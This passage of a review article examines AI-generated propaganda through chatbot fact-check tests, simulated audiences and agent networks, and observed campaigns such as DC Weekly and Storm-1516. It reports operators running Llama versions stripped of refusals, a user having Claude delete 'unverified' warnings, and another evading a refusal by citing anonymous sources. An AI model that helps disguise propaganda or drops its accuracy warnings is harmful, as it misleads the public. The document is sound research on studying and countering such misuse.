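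On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time, and all six corrected the question about the monastery. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the outset, examined the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots were also less likely than the first page of ordinary search results to offer nothing that contradicted the false story. The automatic summaries that search engines place above their results did worse than either.

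The failures could still mislead people. A video impersonating the French magazine *Le Point* claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the real magazine and did not mention until the sixth paragraph of its response that it had found no official confirmation.

In June 2024, NewsGuard had reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false Russian stories in a third of their answers. The two tests used different stories and chatbots, so their results can't measure progress. NewsGuard also has an interest in the results, because in *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* it promotes its own data as a way to keep such falsehoods out of chatbots' answers. That interest would give it more reason to find failures than successes, which makes the favourable 2026 result somewhat more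 credible. Google objected that the questions were unlike those of ordinary users and that some "failed" answers gave useful context.

### Language, topic and web search

NPR's findings are compatible with those of Waight and colleagues because the two tests hardly overlap. NPR asked all its questions in English, the language in which Waight and colleagues expected state media to have less influence. A chatbot could correct a Chinese falsehood for an American user and still give a Chinese user a more flattering account of the Communist Party.

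The topics differed as well. NPR asked questions of fact, such as who shelled a monastery, and did not measure slant. Waight and colleagues measured slant on questions such as whether a political system is democratic or a leader successful, where the conclusion depends partly on which facts the answer includes and how it weighs them. For example, an answer that mentions economic growth and leaves out political prisoners may be slanted even if every sentence in it is true.

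Web search may be the most important difference between the two tests. Waight and colleagues studied what models had absorbed in training, whereas the chatbots in NPR's test could look up each story and find reports that contradicted it. NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of every story in that test. Search helps much less when there is nothing reliable to find. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) examined why chatbots sometimes refer to Kremlin-linked websites. In a small sample, it found little evidence that Russia had "groomed" the models by flooding the web with disinformation. Gaps in credible information could explain the references instead. Wack told NPR of a similar result from his own research, in which AI tools were less accurate when dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

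The wording of a question can also affect which sources a chatbot finds. In *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), a panel transcript from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a speaker described tests in which chatbots cited more Russian state media as the questions became more biased. A chatbot may cite a source to contradict it, but in NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed than in those where it succeeded.

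Neither test covers a citizen who asks about domestic politics in the national language and gets an answer based on a web search, which is the case that would matter most to an authoritarian government. If the government has removed critical reports from the web in that language, a search could reinforce the slant from training instead of correcting it. A model that also searched in English might find what the censors had removed.

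## Simulations without human readers

An audit can establish that a model will write propaganda, but not how an audience would react. Some researchers have language models play the audience as well, which lets them easily test thousands of variants of a message without deceiving anyone. They can also observe a whole campaign at once, which is rarely possible on real platforms because companies restrict access to their data. These advantages matter only if the models behave enough like the people they replace.

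### Simulated speakers

In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested how well small models maintain a political persona in an argument. Four models, all able to run on ordinary computers, took on eight personas ranging from the far left to the far right. They replied to 180 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Half of the 11,520 replies, none of which went online, answered the original post, and the other half answered a comment that had changed the original poster's mind.

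Another model then scored each reply. Persona fidelity is the average of three marks, from 1 to 5, for style, tone and political stance. A separate score measures ideology:

ideology score = 0.6 × match with the persona's ideology + 0.3 × strength of expression + 0.1 if the reply contains typical cues

Olejnik measured extremity only for the far-left and far-right personas. A reply counted as extreme if it was strongly worded and contained cues typical of the persona, such as an appeal to national identity for a far-right persona. The table shows the range of the four models' averages.

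| Measure | Replies to the original post | Replies to a counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| Persona fidelity (1 to 5) | 4.1–4.4 | 4.1–4.3 |
| Ideology score (0.9 to 4.6) | 3.4–3.7 | 3.9–4.1 |
| Extreme replies | 42–64% | 69–85% |

Olejnik concludes that the persona matters more than the model. Model choice accounted for at most about 5 percent of the variation in the fidelity and ideology scores. Olejnik did not formally test the differences between personas, but most of the remaining variation must come from them. The study's design partly explains this result, since the personas differed enormously in politics and manner while the models were all fairly small. The ideology score also rewards forceful expression, so a moderate persona loses points for being moderate. This weakens Olejnik's suggestion that extreme voices are easier to automate than moderate ones.

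The other main finding is that models became more extreme when they had to answer a counter-argument. A plausible reason is that the counter-argument gave them a definite position to attack. But each reply was a single message, so the result doesn't show whether a model would grow steadily more extreme over a long exchange.

The judge was Qwen3, which had also written a quarter of the replies. It gave its own replies the lowest marks for persona fidelity, so it probably wasn't biased towards them. A more serious weakness is that no person checked any of the scores. They changed by at most 0.06 points when Olejnik repeated the judging with randomness switched off, but consistent scores can still be wrong. The study shows that small models can stay in character in short English replies, but it didn't measure whether those replies would persuade anyone.

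Olejnik also proposes a defence: looking for accounts that keep exactly the same stance and manner in every conversation, which might show that they are automated. Some people never waver either, so researchers would need to measure how consistent human partisans are in the same debates to know whether this would work.

### How well models predict experiments on people

The strongest evidence for simulated audiences comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 US survey experiments, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. They showed GPT-4 the same material the participants saw and had it answer the same questions as a representative sample of Americans would. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and human forecasters did no better.

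*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, the version of this work published in *Nature*, reports that the correlation was also high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. This is evidence that the model was not simply remembering published results.

Predicted effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size. Suppose three articles move opinion by 2, 4 and 6 points, and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is perfect, but every prediction is double the real effect. Something close to this happened with GPT-4, which overestimated effects by a factor of about two, as the economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the *Nature* paper. A team that relied on a simulated audience could pick the more persuasive of two articles and still badly misjudge how dangerous it was.

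Even picking the right article may be harder than one would expect from the figure of 0.85. The correlations were lower in a second set of 15 megastudies, large experiments that each test many ways of achieving the same aim. Comparing versions of one propaganda message is more like a megastudy than a collection of unrelated experiments.

Models do worse still when an effect depends on who the reader is or on some other condition. Statisticians call this an interaction, and they call the average effect over everyone a main effect. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) tried to reproduce 133 published findings about media messages with simulated participants, and reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 27 percent of the interactions. *The AI interviewer* summarises a separate replication of 154 psychology experiments, in which GPT-4 reproduced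 76 percent of the main effects and 47 percent of the interactions.

Interactions between message and audience matter a great deal in research on propaganda. For example, the Turkish government's videos deterred its opponents from protesting and encouraged its supporters to act. A simulated audience could match the average response and still miss both effects.

Simulated respondents also tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look almost universal, according to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report (Smith, 2026). Peng and Yang similarly warn that simulated members of a group resemble one another too closely. A simulated audience may therefore split along party lines over a message that real members of the same party would disagree about.

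More information about each person may help. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a project that based its personas on two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The personas reproduced those people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later. But Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a newer study in which such copies of individuals, called "digital twins", did not replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

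Another approach is to train the model on data from experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 210 studies. This improved the models' predictions, even for studies that were not in the training data.

Repeating a simulation is a poor check on its accuracy. In *Consistently Wrong*, a 2026 post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, Jahn and colleagues describe running the same survey about meat substitutes in three successive weeks, with people and with three AI systems. The simulated results came to match earlier simulated results well, but did not come to match the human results equally well.

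### Simulated people who change their minds

Predicting a person's answer is easier than predicting a change of mind. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could predict such changes. They repeated an experiment in which people rated how strongly they believed a statement about immigration or oil, saw other participants' ratings, and could then revise their own. The researchers gave 12 open-weight models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 participants, and showed each simulated participant what the real one had seen.

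The models were poor at guessing where people started. The best of them reached a correlation of only 0.31 with the participants' first ratings. To find out how far others' opinions swayed people and models, the researchers calculated:

social influence = correlation between (others' average rating − own first rating) and (own revised rating − own first rating)

The figure was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, and the highest was 0.55. In a simulated social network, a rumour or a false consensus would probably spread more easily among such models than among people.

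Another of the models' errors could make a simulation understate the effect of propaganda. Models that reason step by step before answering gave an average first rating of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.3 for people. Two thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models may have been better at recognising them. An audience of such models might reject falsehoods that many people would believe. Since one error exaggerates the effect and the other understates it, researchers can't assume that a simulation gives an upper or a lower limit on the effect in people.

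Proma and colleagues used simple personas and tested only open-weight models, so richer personas or the leading commercial models might do better. Larger models were not consistently more accurate than smaller ones.

*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) examined how simulated partisans rate real persuasive messages. Six small models rated how likely they were to endorse each of 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the tweets contained slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear. When playing a typical social media user, the models gave average ratings of 2.9 to ordinary tweets and 2.1 to those with these persuasion techniques. The averages were 3.4 and 2.4 when they played a left-leaning user, and 3.4 for both when they played a right-leaning user. The gaps were much smaller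 for excerpts from news articles.

These figures show how the models portray partisans. Without human ratings of the same tweets, they can't show whether right-leaning users really are more tolerant of such language, and the exaggeration Smith found is a reason for doubt. The tweets with persuasion techniques may also have made different claims from the others. Antelmi and colleagues state that they measured endorsement, not a change in belief.

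### Rehearsing on an authoritarian public

Nearly all of this evidence comes from democracies, mainly the United States. In *Authoritarian Reality Simulation Using Large Language Models*, the political scientist Justin Ho tries to find out whether simulated people also resemble the citizens of authoritarian states. Ho starts from a June 2024 paper in which the Chinese technology company Tencent described how to create a billion personas from web data. According to Ho, Tencent wrote that governments could use the personas to test "new policies, radical initiatives, and social dynamics" before acting.

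Ho worries that this would help authoritarian governments, which have long struggled to learn what citizens think because people who fear punishment often hide their opinions. A government could study simulated citizens instead, and rehearse its methods of control and manipulation on them at very little cost. In *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, Chaudhary and Penn (2024) warn more broadly that simulated individuals and societies could become tools of political control, especially in combination with systems that steer conversations towards a goal.

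Such rehearsals would work only if the personas were realistic. Ho plans to create personas for the 90 countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of attitudes, and ask them about various policies. The project is meant to test whether answers vary by nationality and between authoritarian countries and democracies, and whether these differences match those in the real survey. The project description contains no results.

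Related evidence suggests that simulated opinion will match real opinion better in some countries than in others. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, a study of 125 countries, summarises earlier work in which models predicted opinion best in Western, English-speaking and richer countries. State media in the training data may add another error. Waight and colleagues found that models describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English, so a simulated Chinese citizen could seem more loyal than a real one. A government that tested propaganda on such personas might mistake its own past propaganda for public opinion.

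Even if the personas' answers closely matched the World Values Survey, the match would be hard to interpret, because people in authoritarian countries may hide their views from interviewers. The personas might reproduce what citizens say, which is of limited use to a government that wants to know what citizens would do.

However, a simulated audience can be useful to a propagandist even if it is inaccurate in some respects, because the propagandist may only want to know which of several messages works best. The *Nature* study tested this kind of misuse. According to Bickley, the test indicated that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination posts could still help someone choose the most harmful ones from an existing set.

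### Networks of agents

Other researchers simulate the social network as well as its members. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulates a small platform with 50 agents, which are models that decide when to post, comment or share. Ten were assigned to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 represented ordinary users, half politically close to the campaign and half opposed to it.

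The researchers varied how organised the ten campaigners were. In one version, they knew only the goal. In another, they also knew which other agents shared it. In the most organised version, they met regularly to review their results and agree on tactics. The more organised they were, the more they interacted with one another, shared the same posts and sounded alike, and the sooner the hashtag caught on. But knowing which agents shared their goal produced nearly as much coordination as the meetings did.

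This finding matters for defence because investigators often look for signs of central direction. If agents can coordinate without it, there may be no orders to find, although the unusually dense pattern of mutual sharing would still be visible. The agents worked out how to cooperate without human guidance, but people had given them the goal. The researchers also ran each version only three times.

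The larger simulations in *IO Factory* measure attitudes too. In their main experiments, Olejnik and colleagues compared 13 pairs of runs with 10,000 simulated users each, with and without 1,000 campaigners. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.13 points and support for eating insects by the same amount. In a separate experiment, a campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. All three effects were statistically significant, but this means only that the simulation produced them reliably under its own rules. The central rule is, in simplified form:

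change in attitude = persuasiveness of the post × user's trust in its source × settings fixed in advance

Another model judges how persuasive each post is. The simulation can produce results that are not obvious from this rule. For example, ordinary users wrote almost three times as many posts about Russia as about eating insects, although the campaign changed attitudes to both about equally. At least on this simulated platform, the amount of discussion about a subject was a poor measure of how much the campaign had changed attitudes to it.

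Moltbook is a real website, not a designed experiment. It is organised like Reddit, and AI agents post and comment on it after people register and instruct them. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) analysed 673,127 posts by about 94,000 agents, using GPT-4o-mini to label them. A post counted as political propaganda if it concerned public affairs and deliberately used rhetorical techniques to promote an agenda.

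About 1 percent of all posts met this definition, but they made up 42 percent of the political posts. Only 1,402 agents wrote any, and 50 of them wrote almost half. In the abstract's statement that 4 percent of agents produced 51 percent of the propaganda, "agents" means these 1,402, not all agents on the site. A minority posted nearly the same story repeatedly. Propaganda on human networks is similarly concentrated among a few very active accounts.

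The other agents mostly did not join in. Of the comments under political propaganda, 69 percent were neither political nor propagandistic, and only 6.6 percent were political propaganda. This contrasts with the conformist models in the experiment by Proma and colleagues, but a comment doesn't show whether an agent would have changed its answer to a question.

The 1 percent figure is also approximate. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched those of two human experts fairly well, at 0.64 to 0.71 on a scale that corrects for chance, but even a small error rate can distort the count of something rare. If the model wrongly flagged one ordinary post in 200, those errors would make up nearly half of the 7,012 posts it labelled as political propaganda. Some agents may share an owner, and some may be people pretending to be agents. The posts therefore reflect what people asked their agents to do as well as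 what agents do by themselves, and nothing in the study links the posts to a government.

### What a simulation can stand in for

Simulated audiences can reasonably replace some pilot studies. A team with 100 versions of a message could use one to discard the weakest and show far fewer versions to people. It could also use people's reactions to correct the simulation. Suppose the team tests ten of the versions on people and finds that they move opinion by 6 points on average, where the simulation had predicted 12. It could then halve the predictions for the other 90:

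corrected effect = simulated effect × (average effect on people ÷ average simulated effect)

This works only if the untested versions resemble the tested ones, and it can't recover an interaction that the simulation missed. Hullman, Broska and colleagues point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) that researchers still have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about people.

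Simulated networks can be used to test methods for detecting propaganda campaigns, even if they don't model persuasion realistically. Investigators seldom know for certain which accounts on a real platform belong to a campaign, but in a simulation they do, so they can check whether a method finds those accounts. A method that works in a simulation would still need to be tested on real accounts.

Simulations cannot yet replace experiments for estimating how many people a piece of propaganda would convince. The correction above also requires truthful answers from some of the people concerned, which neither researchers nor the government can easily get in a country where criticising the government is dangerous.

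## Observation of real campaigns

Researchers who observe real campaigns don't have to write propaganda, and the audience they study did not volunteer to take part. But they can't decide who sees a text or hold everything else constant when the propagandist adopts a new tool.

### DC Weekly before and after the switch

In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that DC Weekly, an apparently American news site, belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site, whose journalists did not exist, made false stories look like respectable news. Most were about Ukrainian corruption. One was that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. Linvill and Warren (2023) conclude in the original Clemson report, *Infektion's Evolution*, that the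 campaign spread falsehoods faster, more cheaply and in greater volume than Soviet campaigns had.

Most of DC Weekly's other content was news taken from elsewhere, which made the site look like a working newsroom. *Generative propaganda* used this material to find out when the operators began using a language model. Before 20 September 2023, the researchers could trace every story to a small group of websites, mainly the Russian state broadcaster RT and the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit. DC Weekly had copied the text word for word and sometimes replaced the source's name with its own. From 20 September, searches for passages from the articles found no original, though the facts, quotations and pictures still often matched a story that another outlet had published the same day. One article from that first day included a note saying that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated the article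 and that it did not necessarily reflect the views of Fox News.

The researchers had downloaded a nearly complete record of the site before its exposure, and they analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output was 2.4 times as high after the switch as before it. This comparison leaves out the two months just before the switch, because the site published much less than usual then and including them would have made the increase look larger.

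The articles also covered a wider mix of topics. To measure this, the researchers used a topic model, a program that treats words that tend to occur together as a topic and estimates what share of each article belongs to each topic. With 28 topics, they calculated every article's entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ × log p₁ + p₂ × log p₂ + … + p₂₈ × log p₂₈)

Here p₁ is the share of the article about the first topic, and so on. An article about a single topic scores 0, and the score rises as the content spreads more evenly over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which is about 1.6 times as high, though the researchers call it almost twice as high. If the logarithms are natural, an article that is 92 percent about one topic and 8 percent about another scores 0.28, while a split of 83 to 17 scores 0.46.

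This average measures how mixed the individual articles were, which is not quite the same as the breadth of the site. A site with one article each on football, banking and war would score 0 if each article kept to its subject. The change of sources is more direct evidence of breadth. When the operators were only copying articles, they needed sources that already had the slant they wanted. With a language model, they could add the slant to a story from a mainstream outlet, or translate a story from Russian state media.

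Using a separate classifier, the researchers found more content about guns and crime in October than in June. The increase remained after they accounted for mentions of Ukraine and of Israel, which Hamas attacked on 7 October.

Finally, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, using ten from each period, and measured how much they agreed with the articles' theses, much as Goldstein and colleagues had. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but chance could explain the difference. Readers found the website about equally credible whichever period the articles came from, and their ratings differed by roughly one hundredth of the scale.

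The survey used only ten articles from each period, so it can't prove that the two sets were equally persuasive. It suggests that the operators increased their output without a large loss of quality. The result also agrees with the GPT-3 experiment, although here propagandists rather than researchers produced the text.

### Other causes of the change

The timing makes it likely that the language model helped DC Weekly publish more, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the model's effect from other changes at the same time. After two quiet months, the operators may have received more money or hired more staff, and adopted the model as part of the same expansion. They also changed their sources, and the war that began in October gave news sites more to report.

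The researchers tried to account for this with a regression discontinuity analysis, which fits one trend to the weeks before the switch and another to the weeks after it, then measures the jump between them. This removes the effect of gradual growth, but not the effect of a new budget that arrived in the same week. A similar site run by the same people without a language model would have been a useful comparison. If its output had also more than doubled, the model would probably not have been the main cause.

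Even if the model did cause the increase, faster writing may not be the whole reason. Leaked notes show that the operators also had the model score other outlets' articles for importance, presumably to choose which ones to rewrite. The survey has a related weakness, because the researchers could randomly assign articles to readers, but the operators had decided which stories to publish in each period.

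### Reconstructing a campaign from its mistakes

Exposure stopped the operation only briefly, and similar sites soon appeared. In 2025, VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign digital interference, and Insikt Group, a private threat-research team, exposed a network of French-language sites belonging to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian campaign that also targets Zelenskyy. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct how the campaign produced the sites' articles. They collected 2,646 articles from 84 websites that imitated news media and compared them with 2,385 articles on similar subjects by human journalists, supplied by the publisher of the newspaper *Ouest-France*.

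The most direct evidence is text that the operators forgot to delete. Icard and colleagues used a language model to search for such leaks and found them in 238 articles, about 9 percent of the total, on 50 of the 84 sites. In 115 articles, the leaked text included comments on the instructions or source material given to the model that wrote the article. In 81 it included a claim to an identity or expertise, such as 30 years' experience in a field, and in 42 it included stray English in a French article.

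One article still contained the model's ten-point checklist of how it had complied with the operators' instructions. The list covered rewriting an existing article, hiding its media source, and choosing which political leaders to condemn or praise. It shows what the operators asked for, but not where they learned to write such instructions.

The articles were also repetitive. Nearly 10 percent shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 percent of the journalists' articles. They also contained fewer quotations, which appeared in 11 percent of sentences on average, compared with 32 percent for the journalists. They were vaguer and more negative, and the negativity increased towards the end. For example, an article about thefts of expensive bicycles blamed President Emmanuel Macron's government for ignoring the problem and so worsening an economic crisis.

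The checklist would explain several of these features. A model that has to remove every reference to other media will probably quote fewer people. But Icard and colleagues reproduce the full checklist from only one article, and propaganda may lack sources whether a person or a model writes it. They acknowledge that the two collections differ in authorship, purpose and type of outlet. They also did not check their leak detector against human judgements, so the 9 percent figure is approximate.

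These operators explicitly asked for condemnation, so the openly worded requests that Jose and colleagues gave their models may be more realistic than they seem, at least for imitating this campaign.

Icard and colleagues also tested Insikt Group's conclusion that the operators had run versions of Llama 3 on their own computers. Their method assumes that a language model asked to rewrite a text changes less of it if an AI wrote the original. They measured how much of the text survived:

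similarity = 1 − (number of single-character changes ÷ length of the longer text)

The three versions of Llama that Insikt Group suspected all changed the propaganda less than they changed the journalists' articles, as expected if the group's conclusion is right. But two Mistral models, which Insikt Group had not suspected, did the same, and one of them showed the largest difference. The test therefore supports the conclusion that the propagandists used Llama, but does not rule out Mistral.

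Someone had modified two of the suspected Llama versions to remove their tendency to refuse requests. If Insikt Group is right, the campaign no longer depended on a company's willingness to serve it, as DC Weekly had when it used OpenAI's model, so stricter refusals in commercial chatbots would not have stopped these articles.

### How governments and parties use the technology

Leaks come only from careless operators. *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism* (Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley, 2026) is based instead on 93 interviews about political elites' use of AI in Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Türkiye. It describes all six as countries where democracy has weakened and the line between democratic and authoritarian propaganda has blurred.

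An interview study found that local political, economic and social conditions affected the adoption of AI propaganda more than the technology's capabilities did. Elites mostly adapted methods they already used, including automated accounts, cloned voices and "cheapfakes", crude fakes that require little technology. If this is right, a better model won't lead to the same increase in propaganda everywhere. But interviews depend on what people know and are willing to tell a researcher, so they can't establish how much AI propaganda a country produces or whether it persuades anyone.

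An AI company can directly observe some of the propaganda produced with its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations whose organisers used the company's Claude models. The report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Anthropic linked three accounts to Iranian state propaganda institutions: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, a regional Islamic Propaganda Office and the Bina Cultural Observatory. Much of their use of Claude was office work, such as drafting campaign plans, manuals, ministerial documents and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. The users also turned official intelligence bulletins into messages in six languages and disguised state messages as the work of foreign writers or ordinary citizens. An Iranian user described the task of cultural attachés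 as "not to be the narrator, but the director". During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, one campaign attributed false claims to Western research institutes.

People used four other accounts to do editorial work for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian-language articles, and spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 election. An employee of a state-owned outlet used it to write captions and voiceover scripts, at least one of which was broadcast. In a case linked to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified and the user told it to remove the warnings.

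In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user produced daily material for a radio station founded by the mercenary company Wagner. The user also had Claude score the staff's articles and write employment contracts that required political loyalty. When the user asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, Claude refused, and the user attributed the accusations to anonymous sources instead.

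Much of the work propagandists ask language models to do, such as translating a text or writing a job description, looks harmless on its own. Models may therefore still help propagandists, despite the high refusal rates in Anthropic's tests of simulated campaigns.

Anthropic selected the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such use is. Other companies have found similar operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes one from Russia and one from Iran that hid behind invented journalists and a think tank. Company reports are likely to miss operators who run open-weight models themselves. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, groups in China, Iran and Israel used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous social media accounts.

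### How far real campaigns spread

Anthropic estimates reach with the six-category Breakout Scale. In Category One, a message stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider distribution. The Iranian operations reached Category Three because channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards carried their material on several platforms. The Central African operation reached Category Four, with daily radio broadcasts and pickup by local news outlets.

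By contrast, a commercial network run by a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 invented news sites, but it reached only Category Two and real readers hardly responded. Anthropic reports that most of the content in its nine cases drew little or no genuine engagement, and that it spread furthest when state media distributed it. Anthropic was partly responsible for some of these failures, because it shut down several operations before they could build an audience. The scale also measures only distribution, and a radio programme can reach a whole country without convincing anyone.

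The false stories about Zelenskyy did much better at attracting attention. In an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson describe a new study of 11 such stories from Storm-1516. Each story contained a word, such as "yacht" or "Cartier", that people had hardly ever used in posts about Zelenskyy. The researchers could therefore measure the share of posts on X mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained that word. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted for about 8 percent of those posts on average.

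That is a large share, but it includes people who were mocking or debunking the story, since they had to use the same words. Linvill argues that changing the subject may be the campaign's real aim. Politicians who see a story everywhere may think the public believes it, even if few people do.

The 8 percent figure is also weak evidence of how much AI contributed. Paid or allied influencers introduced the stories to communities that were likely to believe them. At DC Weekly, the rewritten news probably served mainly as a backdrop for the fabricated stories, and a language model can help make such a backdrop convincing without persuading any readers.

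### The gap between the laboratory and the world

Language models have outperformed champion debaters in experiments, but nobody has measured a comparable influence on the public. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their influence on public opinion an open question. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuasion is the easy part and getting people's attention is much harder. The economics can be written as a chain, in which each step reduces the effect:

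average effect on the public = share who receive the message × share of those who pay attention × effect on those who do × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose 20 percent of the public receive a message, 10 percent of those read it, the readers' opinions move by 10 points, and 40 percent of the effect lasts a month. The average change across the public after a month is 0.08 points. A survey experiment can measure the 10-point shift but provides almost no information about the other three numbers.

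*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the boldest claim, that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. Part of the evidence comes from the US midterm elections of November 2026. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, but only 1.7 percent responded, and at most a fifth of those kept going for an hour. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, models moved people by an average of 12.9 points. If everyone who responded to the campaign had moved that much, the average across all the voters contacted would still have been only about 0.2 points.

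This supports the attention explanation, but also shows how easily researchers could miss a real effect. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, a simple survey would need about 350,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points. Surveying the same people before and after would reduce that number, but still leave it large.

Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90 percent of it, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and watching an AI-generated advertisement is different from talking with a skilled debater. A four-point polling error could easily hide a small effect in either direction.

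Distribution is a separate problem from attention, because a message has to reach people before they can ignore it. Anthropic's cases suggest that distribution matters a great deal, since similar tools produced thousands of unread articles for an advertising agency and broadcast material for state media. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful, but far smaller than the price of generating text would suggest.

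Distrust could weaken a message's effect even on people who read it. Tadepalli argues that participants in experiments treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default, whereas people online are more suspicious. The experiments with labels count somewhat against this, because telling Americans that a chatbot was Chinese did not significantly reduce its influence. But those participants had already agreed to a conversation, and outside a study distrust may stop people from starting one.

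A propagandist's claims may gain credibility when someone else's chatbot repeats them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt describes a fake video, linked to Russia, that accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct in October 2026. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. The video's view count would understate the accusation's reach because it would omit people who learned of it only from these tools.

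The remaining explanation is poor measurement. *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (DiResta, 2026) examines a claim that Ukrainian strikes on the Russian technology company Yandex had silenced Russian automated accounts. The evidence did not show this, and shrinking access to platform data makes such claims harder to check. Researchers who can't tell whether accounts have gone quiet will struggle to measure whom those accounts persuaded. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, is more cautious than Tadepalli. Linch thinks AI systems probably do not yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab, but stresses how difficult this is to know.

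These explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Attention | Most people who receive a message ignore it, but those paid to read it change their minds about as much as in experiments. |
| Distribution | Few people receive the message from an unknown site, and the total effect grows when an established outlet carries it. |
| Trust | People who read the same message change their minds less when they know or suspect who sent it. |
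| Poor measurement | A large randomised study finds an effect that view counts and election results had missed. |

Researchers could test most of this without propaganda. A public health agency, for example, could send an accurate message to randomly chosen people, vary which outlet it appears to come from, with the outlets' consent, and pay a random subset to read it. The researchers would record who received and opened the message, then some weeks later survey everyone who was sent it and everyone who wasn't. Surveying only those who opened it would bring back the problem of self-selected readers.

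The answer may differ for propaganda aimed at a government's own citizens. A government that controls television, schools and the main messaging platforms can reach people and, to some extent, get their attention, but it can't make them trust what they hear.

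## When the experiment itself persuades people

An experiment that tests propaganda on human readers gets a positive result only if some of them change their minds. The researchers have then done to those readers, on a small scale, what they fear a propagandist will do. Peng and Yang claim that generated material avoids real-world harm, but in such experiments this can be true only if the new opinions are harmless or the researchers reverse them before the participants leave.

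### How many readers the GPT-3 articles persuaded

Goldstein and colleagues do not say how many people their articles persuaded, but anyone can make a rough estimate from their figures. Each of the 8,221 respondents read two articles, which makes 16,442 readings. GPT-3's articles raised agreement with the theses by 19.1 percentage points and the original propaganda raised it by 23:

16,442 × 0.191 ≈ 3,100

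16,442 × 0.230 ≈ 3,800

Respondents read a mixture of the two, so they agreed with the propagandists' theses between 3,100 and 3,800 more times than they would have without the articles. The number of people involved was smaller, because one respondent could come to agree with two theses. Some of the theses may be roughly true, so not all of these agreements were necessarily false beliefs. If Stafford is right that some respondents agreed only because they had just read the claim, fewer of them were persuaded, but we also learn less about propaganda from the experiment.

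All respondents gave informed consent. Stanford's institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on people, considered the risks to respondents, and a separate ethics board for AI research considered the risks to society. After the survey, respondents saw a notice about propaganda sources, which served as a debriefing, an explanation of what was false or concealed in the study.

The number of agreements that remain depends on how well the debriefing works:

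remaining agreements = readings × effect × (1 − share of the effect that debriefing removes)

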